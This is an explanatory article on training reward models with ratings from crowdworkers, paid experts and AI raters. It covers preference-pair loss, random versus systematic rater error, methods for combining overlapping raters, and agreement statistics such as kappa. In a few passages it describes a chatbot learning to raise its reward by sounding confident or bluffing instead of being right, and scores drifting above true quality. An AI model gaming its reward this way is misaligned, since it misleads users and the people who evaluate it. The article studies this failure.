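# Combining generalist, expert and AI raters when training reward models

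## What raters do and how their judgments train a reward model

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score for how good the response is. Companies that build chatbots train reward models on ratings, then use the scores to train the chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one of several training stages. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and code, developers can reward the chatbot for passing the check. Ratings matter most where no such check exists, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says is the case for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

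Ratings can come from generalists, experts or AI models. A generalist rater has no special training in the subject of the response and is often a crowdworker. An expert rater has professional or academic competence in that subject. An AI rater is a language model prompted to judge another model's output. A developer can use all three kinds at once, though Lambert notes that the leading companies' balance of human and AI ratings is not public.

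### From a pair to a score

Most ratings concern a preference pair, which is two responses to the same prompt with a label marking the better one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential paper from the AI company Anthropic, includes an example in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests Google. In the other, it explains the Electoral College fluently but gets the numbers wrong, claiming that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 votes to win. (There are 538, and a winner needs 270.) Anthropic's researchers used the pair as a test and counted the honest but useless response as the better one.

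In ordinary data collection, the two responses come from the chatbot under training or a close relative of it. The rater sees them side by side and picks one, usually on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Most of that detail is then lost. Bai and colleagues dropped the pairs where the rater expressed only the weakest preference, and treated all the others as binary and of equal weight. The reward model receives a prompt, a winner and a loser, without the rater's reasons or caveats. The winner is not necessarily correct, since both responses may be wrong and one merely less so.

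The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. To connect scores with labels, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring A to B depend on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, so a score of 3 on one question is not comparable with a 3 on another.

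Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a pair with winner $w$ and loser $l$, the loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

This is logistic regression on score differences. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the method recovers the scores that govern the raters' choices, a result that *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces through two decades of statistical work. Those scores don't necessarily track quality.

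### What a wrong label does

The slope of the loss determines how much each label raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The size of the slope equals the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite outcome. Suppose A's score is already 2.2 higher than B's, so the model gives A a 90% chance of winning. Another label for A has a loss of about 0.1 and a slope of 0.1. A mistaken label for B has a loss of 2.3 and a slope of 0.9 in the opposite direction, enough to cancel nine correct labels for A.

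The pushes balance when the predicted probability matches the share $p$ of labels that favour A, which happens at

$$r_A - r_B = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If raters who would choose A 90% of the time click the wrong button at random on a fifth of all occasions, the share for A falls to 74% and its learned lead shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05, but A still ranks above B. Random mistakes shrink the differences between scores without changing their order, as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same effect with a temperature that divides every score difference. If the temperature doubles, raters who labelled a pair correctly 90% of the time do so only 75% of the time.

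The last step is to train the chatbot. It writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No rater looks at these responses during training, so if the reward model gives high scores to a certain kind of bad answer, the chatbot will produce more of it. On the election question, the reward models that Bai and colleagues had trained scored the fluent answer with the wrong numbers much higher. Bai and colleagues suspect that the models made this mistake partly because a person had written the example, while the training data contained only model-written text.

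### Who does the rating

For years, the raters were usually small groups of crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues invited US-based workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and found that roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. They kept the prolific workers who wrote well, guessing that good writers would also be good judges, and did not select on the quality of the labels. When they checked afterwards, their own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found that almost all of those training large language models on feedback used crowdworkers, mostly fewer than 100 people. In one project, five people gave half of the feedback.

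Another Anthropic project, Constitutional AI, introduced AI raters in 2022 by having a language model use a written principle to choose between two responses. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the project's reward model was trained on AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

AI companies later recruited professionals in large numbers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", reports that chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable to be of much use. Outside software, there was seldom an objective test of good work, so AI companies set out to buy such tests from people who do the work for a living. The start-up Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruitment platform for engineers, became a supplier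 of this labour. By August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day (The Star, *The work of helping AI destroy work*, 2026), or about $133 each.

Human labels now cost about a hundred times as much as AI labels, and sometimes more. Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and an AI label at less than a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 for a crowdworker's sample and one or two cents for a synthetic one, which includes writing the conversation as well as judging it. At those rates, 100,000 helpfulness pairs would cost about $130,000 from crowdworkers and $1,000 to $2,000 from AI. The gap was smaller in 2023, when *RLAIF vs. RLHF* put a human label at 67 cents and an AI label at 6 cents.

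Experts are paid by the hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists advertised rates of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. At $400 an hour, an attorney who spent 15 minutes on one pair would cost $100, about the price of 10,000 AI labels.

Human ratings also take longer to collect than AI ratings. By Lambert's account, a contract with a data vendor typically runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and even a small one may cost half a million dollars. Buyers must book mathematicians and programmers weeks ahead and discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. An AI rater needs a prompt and some computing time. Banerjee and colleagues had their AI rater judge each pair of responses 32 times, randomizing the order of the two responses, and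 took the majority verdict.

The work has also split by type of rater. Generalists mostly compare chat replies or summaries and say which is more helpful or, in safety tests, more harmful. Experts do some of this too, but they spend much of their time writing the standards others will judge by. The Mercor contractors described by 凤凰网 wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. One such task took several hours. AI raters do the bulk labelling and also apply such lists, called rubrics, to thousands of responses, so an expert's judgment can reach the reward model through an AI rater.

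### How often a rater is right, and how it goes wrong

Ranking the rater pools by price does not reliably rank them by quality, because raters vary even within the expert pool. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a better-paid workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and people who recently finished advanced degrees. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* shows advertised pay in law, medicine and finance ranging from $24 to $300 an hour on the same day in December 2026. A job board's listings are rough evidence, and pay is a poor measure of skill, but raters across that range probably differ in how well they judge.

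A rater's competence, meaning how often the rater is right, depends on the individual and the kind of item, so it has to be measured. Whether the rater is a human or an AI is known in advance and indicates which errors to expect. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data is the reverse. People get tired, misread and differ from one another, while a language model gives much the same verdict every time. In Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness data, the AI rater sided with its own majority in 91.9% of its votes. They point out that such consistency does not show that the verdicts match what people prefer.

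The rule is only half right about people, though, because their labels can also be biased in the sense that Lambert reserves for machines. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the crowdworkers still often preferred responses with web links that led nowhere. Few raters checked the links, which would have taken seconds, so their labels rewarded responses for looking well sourced.

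### Why the two kinds of error behave differently

If raters are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 11 is right about 92% of the time, and a majority of 101 almost always. Reward models rarely get 101 labels for a single pair, but they get a similar benefit because thousands of different pairs share features. If raters usually prefer clear explanations, a few pairs in which a tired rater chose the muddled one will hardly change what the model learns about clarity.

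Experiments support this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested a reward model on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with known answers. Its accuracy was 84.3% with clean training labels and 80.4% when a quarter of them were randomly corrupted. It fell close to guessing, at 53.2%, only when the labels were entirely random. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated noise changed a third of 300,000 labels, but the scaling trend that the paper's theory predicts still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. Random errors do increase the amount of data needed.

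Systematic error does not respond to more data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard case, a rater who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Write $q$ for the real quality of a response, let $f$ be 1 if it sounds confident and 0 if not, and let $b$ be the size of the raters' weakness for confidence. Their choices then follow

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big((q_A - q_B) + b\,(f_A - f_B)\big)$$

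and the reward model that fits them best is $r = q + b f$. With $b = 1$, a confident response that is half a point worse than its rival still wins 62% of the time. A million further labels from the same raters would only pin down the value of $b$ more exactly. The chatbot's training then finds the cheapest way to raise the score, and sounding confident is cheaper than being right.

One rater can be much more useful than another even if both are right 75% of the time. Random errors make the reward model's scores noisier, but a rater who errs whenever a false answer sounds authoritative trains it to reward bluffing.

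Random errors, however, average out only with enough data. In a finite dataset, they lead the reward model to score some responses too high by chance, and training can push the chatbot toward those responses too. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a chatbot against one while scoring it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. Because the same crowd had labelled both halves, both reward models learned any habits the whole crowd shared. The comparison could not reveal those habits, so the true gap between score and quality may have been wider.

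### Several labels for one pair

Return to the election question, and suppose that three generalists choose the fluent answer while a political scientist and an AI rater choose the honest one. The loss can take a share in place of a verdict. With $q$ now standing for the share of belief that the honest answer is better, and $\Delta$ for its lead in score, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

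If each rater gets one vote, $q = 0.4$ and the fluent answer leads by 0.4. If only the political scientist's vote counts, $q = 1$. If the AI rater voted 32 times, as in Banerjee and colleagues' procedure, and every vote counted, the honest answer would win by 33 votes to 3 and lead by 2.4, with 32 of its 33 votes coming from the AI rater.

Simply pooling the sources is not a safe default. Banerjee and colleagues tried it with a budget of $13,000, spending 95% to 99% on human data and the rest on synthetic data. On average, no mixture beat the better of the two pure sources. Their result is a limited guide to raters because the synthetic data differed in its conversations as well as its labels, an AI judge scored the outcome, and they trained the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. But the training algorithm had no information about which labels to trust more, or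 on which pairs. For the election question, a defensible $q$ depends on whether the political scientist had private information (evidence about the answer that the generalists lacked) and on whether the three generalists judged independently or were all misled by the same fluent paragraph.

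## What each kind of rater knows that the others do not

The political scientist, the AI rater and the three generalists all read the same prompt and the same two answers about presidential elections. They can still have private information, because people who look at the same thing use different parts of it. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed an experiment in which 416 undergraduates guessed the weights of 20 people from the same photographs, and their guesses differed. Satopää and colleagues define a person's information as whatever shaped the guess, because evidence that someone saw but ignored never reaches whoever combines the guesses.

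Raters also bring their own knowledge. If only the political scientist knows that there are 538 electors, that number is private information, even though anyone could have looked it up.

Generalists know what it is like to be an ordinary user. They can tell whether an explanation makes sense to someone who doesn't already understand the subject, whether the tone is irritating, and what someone asking the question usually wants. Experts may be worse at judging whether an explanation is clear, since they can follow even a muddled one. But they know the facts and standards of their field, and can tell what an answer leaves out. For example, a lawyer can notice that an answer about a contract omits an important exception, even if every sentence in it is true.

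An AI rater can recall information from many fields and, in some set-ups, use a search engine. Its consistency means less noise obscures the evidence it used, though consistency isn't itself evidence about any particular response.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, compared how accurately people and an AI rater fact-checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot. The people were paid participants recruited through the website Prolific and not selected for skill at fact-checking. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was its most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed with that answer. The AI rater judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for a single person on average and 80.6% for a majority vote of the people. On the 280 sentences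 where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower, however, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the people's majority vote.

The human raters therefore had something to add, because an AI rater that made good use of all their evidence would have done at least as well as they did on sentences selected by its own confidence. The experiment doesn't show whether they found evidence that the AI rater's searches had missed or read the same evidence better. Some of their lead may also be an artefact, because the gold labels came from other human raters, who could have made the same mistakes.

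### Are people by definition the authority on human values?

Jain and colleagues also argue for keeping people among the raters, whoever is better at checking facts, because people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI on questions of human preference. An AI rater that favors a response nobody wants is wrong about what people prefer, however capable it is. Jain and colleagues add that human values keep changing, and that an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

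An AI rater's judgment of what people like is a prediction that only people's reactions can confirm or refute. But a human label on a particular pair of responses isn't necessarily more accurate than an AI label.

The rater is usually not the user. Satopää and colleagues distinguish opinion polls, which ask people whom they will vote for, from prediction polls, which ask who they think will win. A liberal in a conservative state may well answer the two differently. Raters asked "Which response do you prefer?" are answering an opinion poll, and they have special authority on their own preferences. If they are asked instead which response a user would find more helpful, they are making a prediction, and an AI rater might make a better one.

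People can also misreport their own preferences. The crowdworkers who rewarded dead web links presumably did not want them. A commenter on a blog post about the research by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues wrote that people give different answers in different contexts, sometimes disagree with their own answer when asked about it, and may even endorse the output of another process, such as an AI, over it. The commenter also expects AI to become able to predict what people will do in situations they have never faced.

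Suppose an AI rater correctly predicts what most users want 90% of the time, while a single generalist's choice matches it 75% of the time. The AI label is then better evidence of what users want, even if the AI rater wants nothing itself. The argument from definition is a good reason to check AI raters against people and to collect fresh human labels when chatbots are put to new uses, but not to rank every human label above every AI label. It also doesn't settle which people to ask, since doctors and patients may want different things from a medical answer.

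### The value of one more rater

Comparing such different contributions takes a common measure. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a signal as the amount by which it could reduce the expected loss of a decision. Let $Y$ be the unknown truth (here, how good a response is), $S$ a rater's report, and $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong estimate. The value of the report is

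$$v(S) = \min_{d}\, \mathbb{E}[L(Y,d)] \;-\; \min_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}[L(Y,\delta(S))]$$

The first term is the loss from the best decision $d$ made without the report. The second is the loss from the best rule $\delta$ for turning the report into a decision. The value can't be negative, because a decision-maker can ignore the report. If the loss is squared error, $v(S)$ is the share of the variance of $Y$ that the report removes.

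A developer who already has an expert's report $H$ needs a different quantity, the marginal value of adding an AI rater's report $A$:

$$v(A \mid H) = v(A,H) - v(H)$$

Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of $v(A \mid H)$ to $v(A)$ can be anything from zero upwards. It is close to zero when an AI system and a radiologist read the same X-ray and use the same features. The radiologist then gains almost nothing from the AI system, even if it is excellent and a patient without a doctor would gain a lot from it.

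At the opposite extreme, two raters can be valuable together even though each has no value alone. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI system, using separate evidence, each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. The chance that a patient has the disease is only 6.5% after one flag, but 83.1% after two. If doctors treat only patients who are more likely than not to be ill, one flag alone never changes the decision, but two flags do. Similarly, two raters who look useless in separate tests might together catch rare but dangerous errors in chatbot responses.

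### Ten clues

A small example shows why the rater who is best alone may not be the best one to add. Suppose the quality of a response is the sum of ten independent clues, each equally likely to raise or lower it and each accounting for a tenth of the variation. If raters pass on the clues themselves, a rater's value under squared error is the number of clues the rater uses.

An expert uses clues 1 to 4, a large AI rater uses 3 to 8, a small AI rater uses 3 to 7, and a generalist uses only clue 9; none of them detects clue 10.

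| Rater | Clues | Value alone | Added to the expert | Added to the expert and the large AI rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1–4 | 4 | | |
| Large AI rater | 3–8 | 6 | 4 | |
| Small AI rater | 3–7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Generalist | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A developer who can afford three of the four raters and picks the three best will leave out the generalist, who is by far the worst, and cover eight clues. Replacing the small AI rater with the generalist raises the total to nine.

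Amin and colleagues measure information overlap, $\lambda$, as the share of the AI rater's clues that the human also has. The large AI rater has six clues and the expert has four. They share two, so $\lambda$ is one third. The overlap would be one half if it were measured as the share of the expert's clues that the large AI rater also has.

A stronger AI rater won't necessarily overlap less. If it gets stronger by picking up more clues at random from the same pool, the ratio of new to redundant clues stays constant, and $\lambda$ stays about the same. Amin and colleagues expect $\lambda$ to change when the pool itself grows, as it might if an AI rater gained a search engine or the ability to look at images.

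### The partial information model

In practice raters don't hand over their clues. They hand over a verdict or a score, which mixes the clues together. Statisticians met this problem in forecasting, where many people estimate the chance of the same event. The traditional approach treats the differences between forecasts as noise around a true value and removes the noise by averaging. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, proposed a different account, the partial information model. In it, forecasters differ because each has used a different part of the evidence, and forecaster $j$ reports the expected value of the target given that part:

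$$X_j = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathcal{F}_j]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_j$ is the evidence that forecaster $j$ used. The variance of a forecaster's reports across many questions then measures how much the forecaster knows, because someone who knows nothing gives the same answer every time, and knowing more makes the answers vary more between questions. The covariance between two forecasters' reports measures how much of their information they share.

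Satopää and colleagues illustrate why overlap in evidence matters with a basket that holds one fair coin and one coin with two heads. Someone draws a coin, and two observers each see it land heads once. Each correctly puts the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the combined answer is still 2/3, but if they watched two different flips of it, the answer is 4/5. We can't tell from the reports which answer is right, because they are identical in both cases, and averaging them always gives 2/3. Averaging therefore suits forecasters who share most of their evidence. When their evidence is separate, the combined forecast should be more extreme than the average.

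If $\Sigma$ is the matrix of variances and covariances, and the reports and the target vary around zero, the best linear estimate from the reports is

$$\hat{Y} = \operatorname{diag}(\Sigma)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} X$$

For the expert and the large AI rater, the variances are 4 and 6 (their numbers of clues) and the covariance is 2 (the clues they share). The formula gives

$$\hat{Y} = 0.6\,X_{\text{expert}} + 0.8\,X_{\text{AI}}$$

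The weights add up to 1.4, so the estimate is not an average. It captures 7.2 clues' worth of information, although the expert and the large AI rater used eight clues between them. The other 0.8 is lost because each rater reports only a total, which doesn't show which part of it is shared. The large AI rater's report therefore adds 3.2 clues to the expert's, not 4. The small AI rater's report now adds 0.05 of a clue instead of nothing, because the difference between the two AI totals reveals clue 8. The generalist's report still adds a full clue.

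Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, suggest one more question that can recover the loss, which is to ask a forecaster to predict what another will report. The expert knows clues 3 and 4 but not clues 5 to 8, which are as likely to be good as bad. The expert's best prediction of the large AI rater's total is therefore the sum of clues 3 and 4, which is the shared part. Adding the two totals and subtracting this prediction counts each of the eight clues once. Frongillo and colleagues show that $n$ forecasters need only $n$ questions of a related kind, in which each forecaster in turn estimates what the earlier answers have left out.

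But the expert must know what kind of evidence the other rater uses, and few crowdworkers could say what evidence a language model uses to judge a response. Asking raters to write down their reasons may be a more practical way to find out, but standard preference labels don't record those reasons.

Satopää and colleagues tested their 2015 version of the model on real data, using the guessed weights and forecasts of political events from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. It beat the usual averages on both. This is good evidence that people's judgments differ for reasons other than noise, at least where the right answer later becomes known.

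### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating shared evidence as if it were independent. Suppose a developer simply adds the expert's total to the large AI rater's. Clues 3 and 4 then count twice and clues 9 and 10 don't count at all, which leaves an error worth four clues. The large AI rater alone leaves an error of the same size, since it misses clues 1, 2, 9 and 10. The developer has paid for an expert without reducing the error, because double-counting two clues offsets the gain from the two that only the expert had. When totals are simply added, another rater helps only if more than half of that rater's clues are new.

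Amin and colleagues study a person who makes this mistake after receiving an AI recommendation. In their version each clue is a noisy measurement of the truth, and a source's strength is its precision, the inverse of the variance of its errors. Write $\tau_H$ for the person's strength, $\tau_A$ for the AI's and $\tau_0$ for the strength of what was known beforehand. Let $T$ be the sum of all three. With the AI's help, the person's expected squared error is

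$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T}\right)$$

The fraction in front is the error the person would have if the evidence were independent, and the bracket adds the penalty for overlap. The person's error without help is $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$, and the AI's error alone is $1/(\tau_0+\tau_A)$. The overlap and the AI's strength determine which of the three errors is smallest. The thresholds below are for $\tau_0 = \tau_H = 1$, so the AI's strength is a multiple of the person's.

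| Overlap $\lambda$ | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | never | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| Intermediate (0.67) | below 0.68 | from 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| High (0.85) | below 1 | never | above 1 |

When overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps, because it brings more new evidence than old. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI does harm because the person double-counts more than they learn, so the AI has to pass a threshold of strength before it is worth consulting. Overlap is high above $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\tau_H}{2(\tau_0+\tau_H)}$, which is 0.75 here, and the combination is then never the best of the three.

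A person who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse with the AI than without it, so all the harm in the table comes from misjudging the overlap. When raters work separately, the developer who adds up their votes is the one who could make this mistake. The developer's mistake is easier to fix than an expert's habits, as long as the developer has some idea of the overlap.

### What trust changes

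The same researchers have also adapted the model to a choice between two answers, which is closer to a preference pair. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, also allow people to differ in how well they notice overlap and how far they trust the AI. The person chooses by the sign of

$$w_H\,\ell_H + w_A\,\ell_A$$

where $\ell_H$ and $\ell_A$ are the log-odds that the person's and the AI's evidence give to one of the answers. For someone blind to overlap, $w_H$ is 1 and $w_A$ equals the person's trust in the AI, $\beta$, with 1 meaning full trust. A weak AI then does harm when

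$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{\beta}{2}$$

The limit is still one half with full trust. In this range, a more capable AI can make the person less accurate because it gives them more evidence to count twice.

Distrust therefore offers some protection against a weak AI. At an overlap of 0.9, an AI must be 0.8 times as strong as a fully trusting person before it helps, but only 0.6 times as strong as a person with half as much trust. But a distrustful person makes poor use of a strong AI. At an overlap of 0.5, the AI alone outperforms the person and AI together once it is 1.41 times as strong as a half-trusting person, compared with 1.62 times for a fully trusting one.

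Kong and colleagues estimated these quantities from ChatBench, an experiment in which crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions alone, then again after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, both far behind current models. Across 2,199 pairs of answers, the estimated overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. The workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight they should have ($\beta = 0.285$). At that level of trust, overlap would have to exceed 0.86 for a weak AI to harm even a worker who was blind to the overlap. The data also ruled out the possibility that workers were completely blind to it. The workers lost accuracy mainly by trusting the AI too little, and double-counting had little effect.

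Mathematicians might overlap with an AI far more than crowdworkers do, so the estimates are a poor guide to expert raters. Low overlap can also mean that the workers' stated confidence carried little information of any kind. The near-zero figure for moral reasoning doesn't support the claim that people are the authority on values, because the questions came with an answer key.

### Where rating differs from forecasting

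The partial information model assumes that forecasts are calibrated, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. But most raters give only a choice or a point on a short scale, not a probability. They also misread some of their clues, as when a crowdworker takes a dead link as a sign of good sourcing, which never happens in the ten-clue example. Satopää and colleagues set bias aside because they think it should be removed before forecasts are combined, but with ratings, removing it is much of the work.

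The model also assumes that everyone has the same background beliefs and interprets evidence the same way. But a doctor may find a long list of caveats careful while a patient finds it evasive. Satopää and colleagues note that one could model how each forecaster interprets evidence separately, but that these differences would be nearly impossible to identify in practice.

The clues in a chatbot's response are rarely independent. Fluent answers also tend to be long and confident, so a generalist who responds to fluency may be using part of what an AI rater has already detected as length or confidence. Frongillo and colleagues consider extending their method to correlated signals perhaps its most pressing task. The effect of one clue can also depend on another. Clear prose improves an answer about the Electoral College if the numbers are right, but makes it more misleading if they are wrong.

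Estimating overlap also requires suitable data. The 2015 method needs the same forecasters to judge at least two related questions, and preferably many more. A developer who sends each pair to only one rater can't calculate the covariance between raters.

The assumption of a single target fits worst. A forecast can be checked against the outcome, and answers to the election question can be checked against the number of electors. Much of what raters judge can't be checked this way. If an expert wants a full answer and a generalist wants a short one, both may be reporting their preferences correctly, and no later event will show which was right.

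## How far generalists, experts and AI raters agree

Developers can measure how often raters agree even when no later event will show which rater was right. Raw percentages overstate agreement because some of it happens by chance. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of pairs, but two people choosing at random would agree on about half.

### Agreement beyond chance

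Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters have got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. If the researchers and the crowdworkers each picked the first response half the time, their 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.26.

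Chance agreement depends on how common each label is. Suppose a doctor and an AI rater each check 100 medical answers for dangerous advice. Each flags ten answers, including four that both flag, so they agree on 88 answers and disagree on 12. If each had flagged ten answers at random, they would still have agreed on 82 on average ($0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$), so kappa is only 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. If each had flagged half of the answers, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

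Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed rate of disagreement, and $D_e$ is the rate that would result from pooling all the raters' labels and dealing them out again at random. In the medical example these are 0.12 and about 0.18, so alpha is also about 0.33. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some skipped some items.

Both statistics can be low when one label is rare, even if the raters seldom disagree. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean each read the same 100 political texts and marked the ones that dealt with commercial issues. On average, pairs of them agreed on about 90% of the texts, but alpha was 0.37 because so few texts qualified. In such a sample, changing a single label can change alpha a lot.

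For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. This kappa also falls when one rater scores more generously than another. If one rater gives every response one point more than another, and each rater's scores have a variance of 1, their weighted kappa is 0.67, even though they rank the responses identically. A reward model trained on preference pairs would learn the same thing from both raters. A low weighted kappa can therefore overstate how differently two pools would label pairs.

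### Experts as the yardstick

The conventional cut-offs for kappa, under which 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" and anything higher is "substantial", are arbitrary. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, argue for comparing an AI rater's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another on the same question. If experts can't agree, the question may be too vague for anyone to answer consistently, and an AI rater's disagreement with one of them is not evidence of a fault. If they do agree, a rater who disagrees with them has probably missed something.

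The usual alternative is to treat the experts' consensus as a gold label and score the other raters against it. On a rating scale, these scores depend heavily on the evaluator's choices. One question in the same research asked, on a seven-point scale, how far a reply would make someone feel accepted. The crowd's F1 score against one expert (a standard measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 100) ranged from 45 to 94.7, depending on the cutoff between "no" and "yes".

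A rater can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with one another. Suppose three experts are each right 85% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree 74.5% of the time, but a perfect rater would agree with each of them 85% of the time. Their majority verdict is right 94% of the time, so it is easier to match than any one expert's. An AI rater that is right only 78% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the experts', would agree with the majority about as often as the experts agree with one another. An AI rater's agreement rate therefore depends on whether researchers compare it with individual experts or with a panel's consensus.

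### Where AI raters come close to experts

Kumar and colleagues collected 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another tries to help. They took 50 from each of four collections. Each collection had its own framework, a set of questions for judging the replies, and the four frameworks had 21 questions in all. Three experts (two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar) gave 3,150 ratings, and three AI models gave another 3,150. The 2,844 crowd ratings came partly from the published collections and partly from newly recruited workers.

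The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts' median rating and the main AI rater (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro), and 0.33 between the experts' median rating and the crowd's average. The AI rater also tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with each other. Across the 21 questions, expert-expert agreement correlated 0.67 with expert-AI agreement but only 0.17 with expert-crowd agreement.

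The table gives the weighted kappas for eight of the questions. The figure for experts is the median of the three possible pairs.

| What the question asked about the reply | Between experts | Experts and AI | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explores the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
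| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Shows understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validates the person's emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Communicates an understanding of the person's experiences | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Is fluent and easy to understand | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Experts agreed most when they could point to particular words, such as a question or a piece of advice. They could not consistently judge whether a reply showed understanding or validated someone's emotions. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to having to guess what the helper meant and how the other person felt. That doesn't explain the low agreement on fluency. Perhaps nearly all the replies were fluent, which would leave little variation for the experts to agree on, as with the rare flags in the medical example.

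The AI rater did worst at judging whether a reply dismissed the other person's emotions. Experts agreed moderately well with each other on this question, but the AI rater hardly agreed with them at all. The question would matter more than most to a developer who wanted to catch hurtful replies, and the median of 0.60 doesn't reflect the AI rater's poor result on it.

The comparison also favoured the AI rater in two ways. It was compared with the median rating of three experts, which, as in the example above, is easier to match than one expert's rating. Its prompt included three conversations that experts had already scored and a description of good empathic communication written by the research team, which included all three experts. In addition, the correlation of 0.67 rests on fewer than 21 separate tests, because many questions overlapped. For eight of the nine questions in one framework,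 the answers to the other eight predicted more than 90% of the variation in an expert's ratings.

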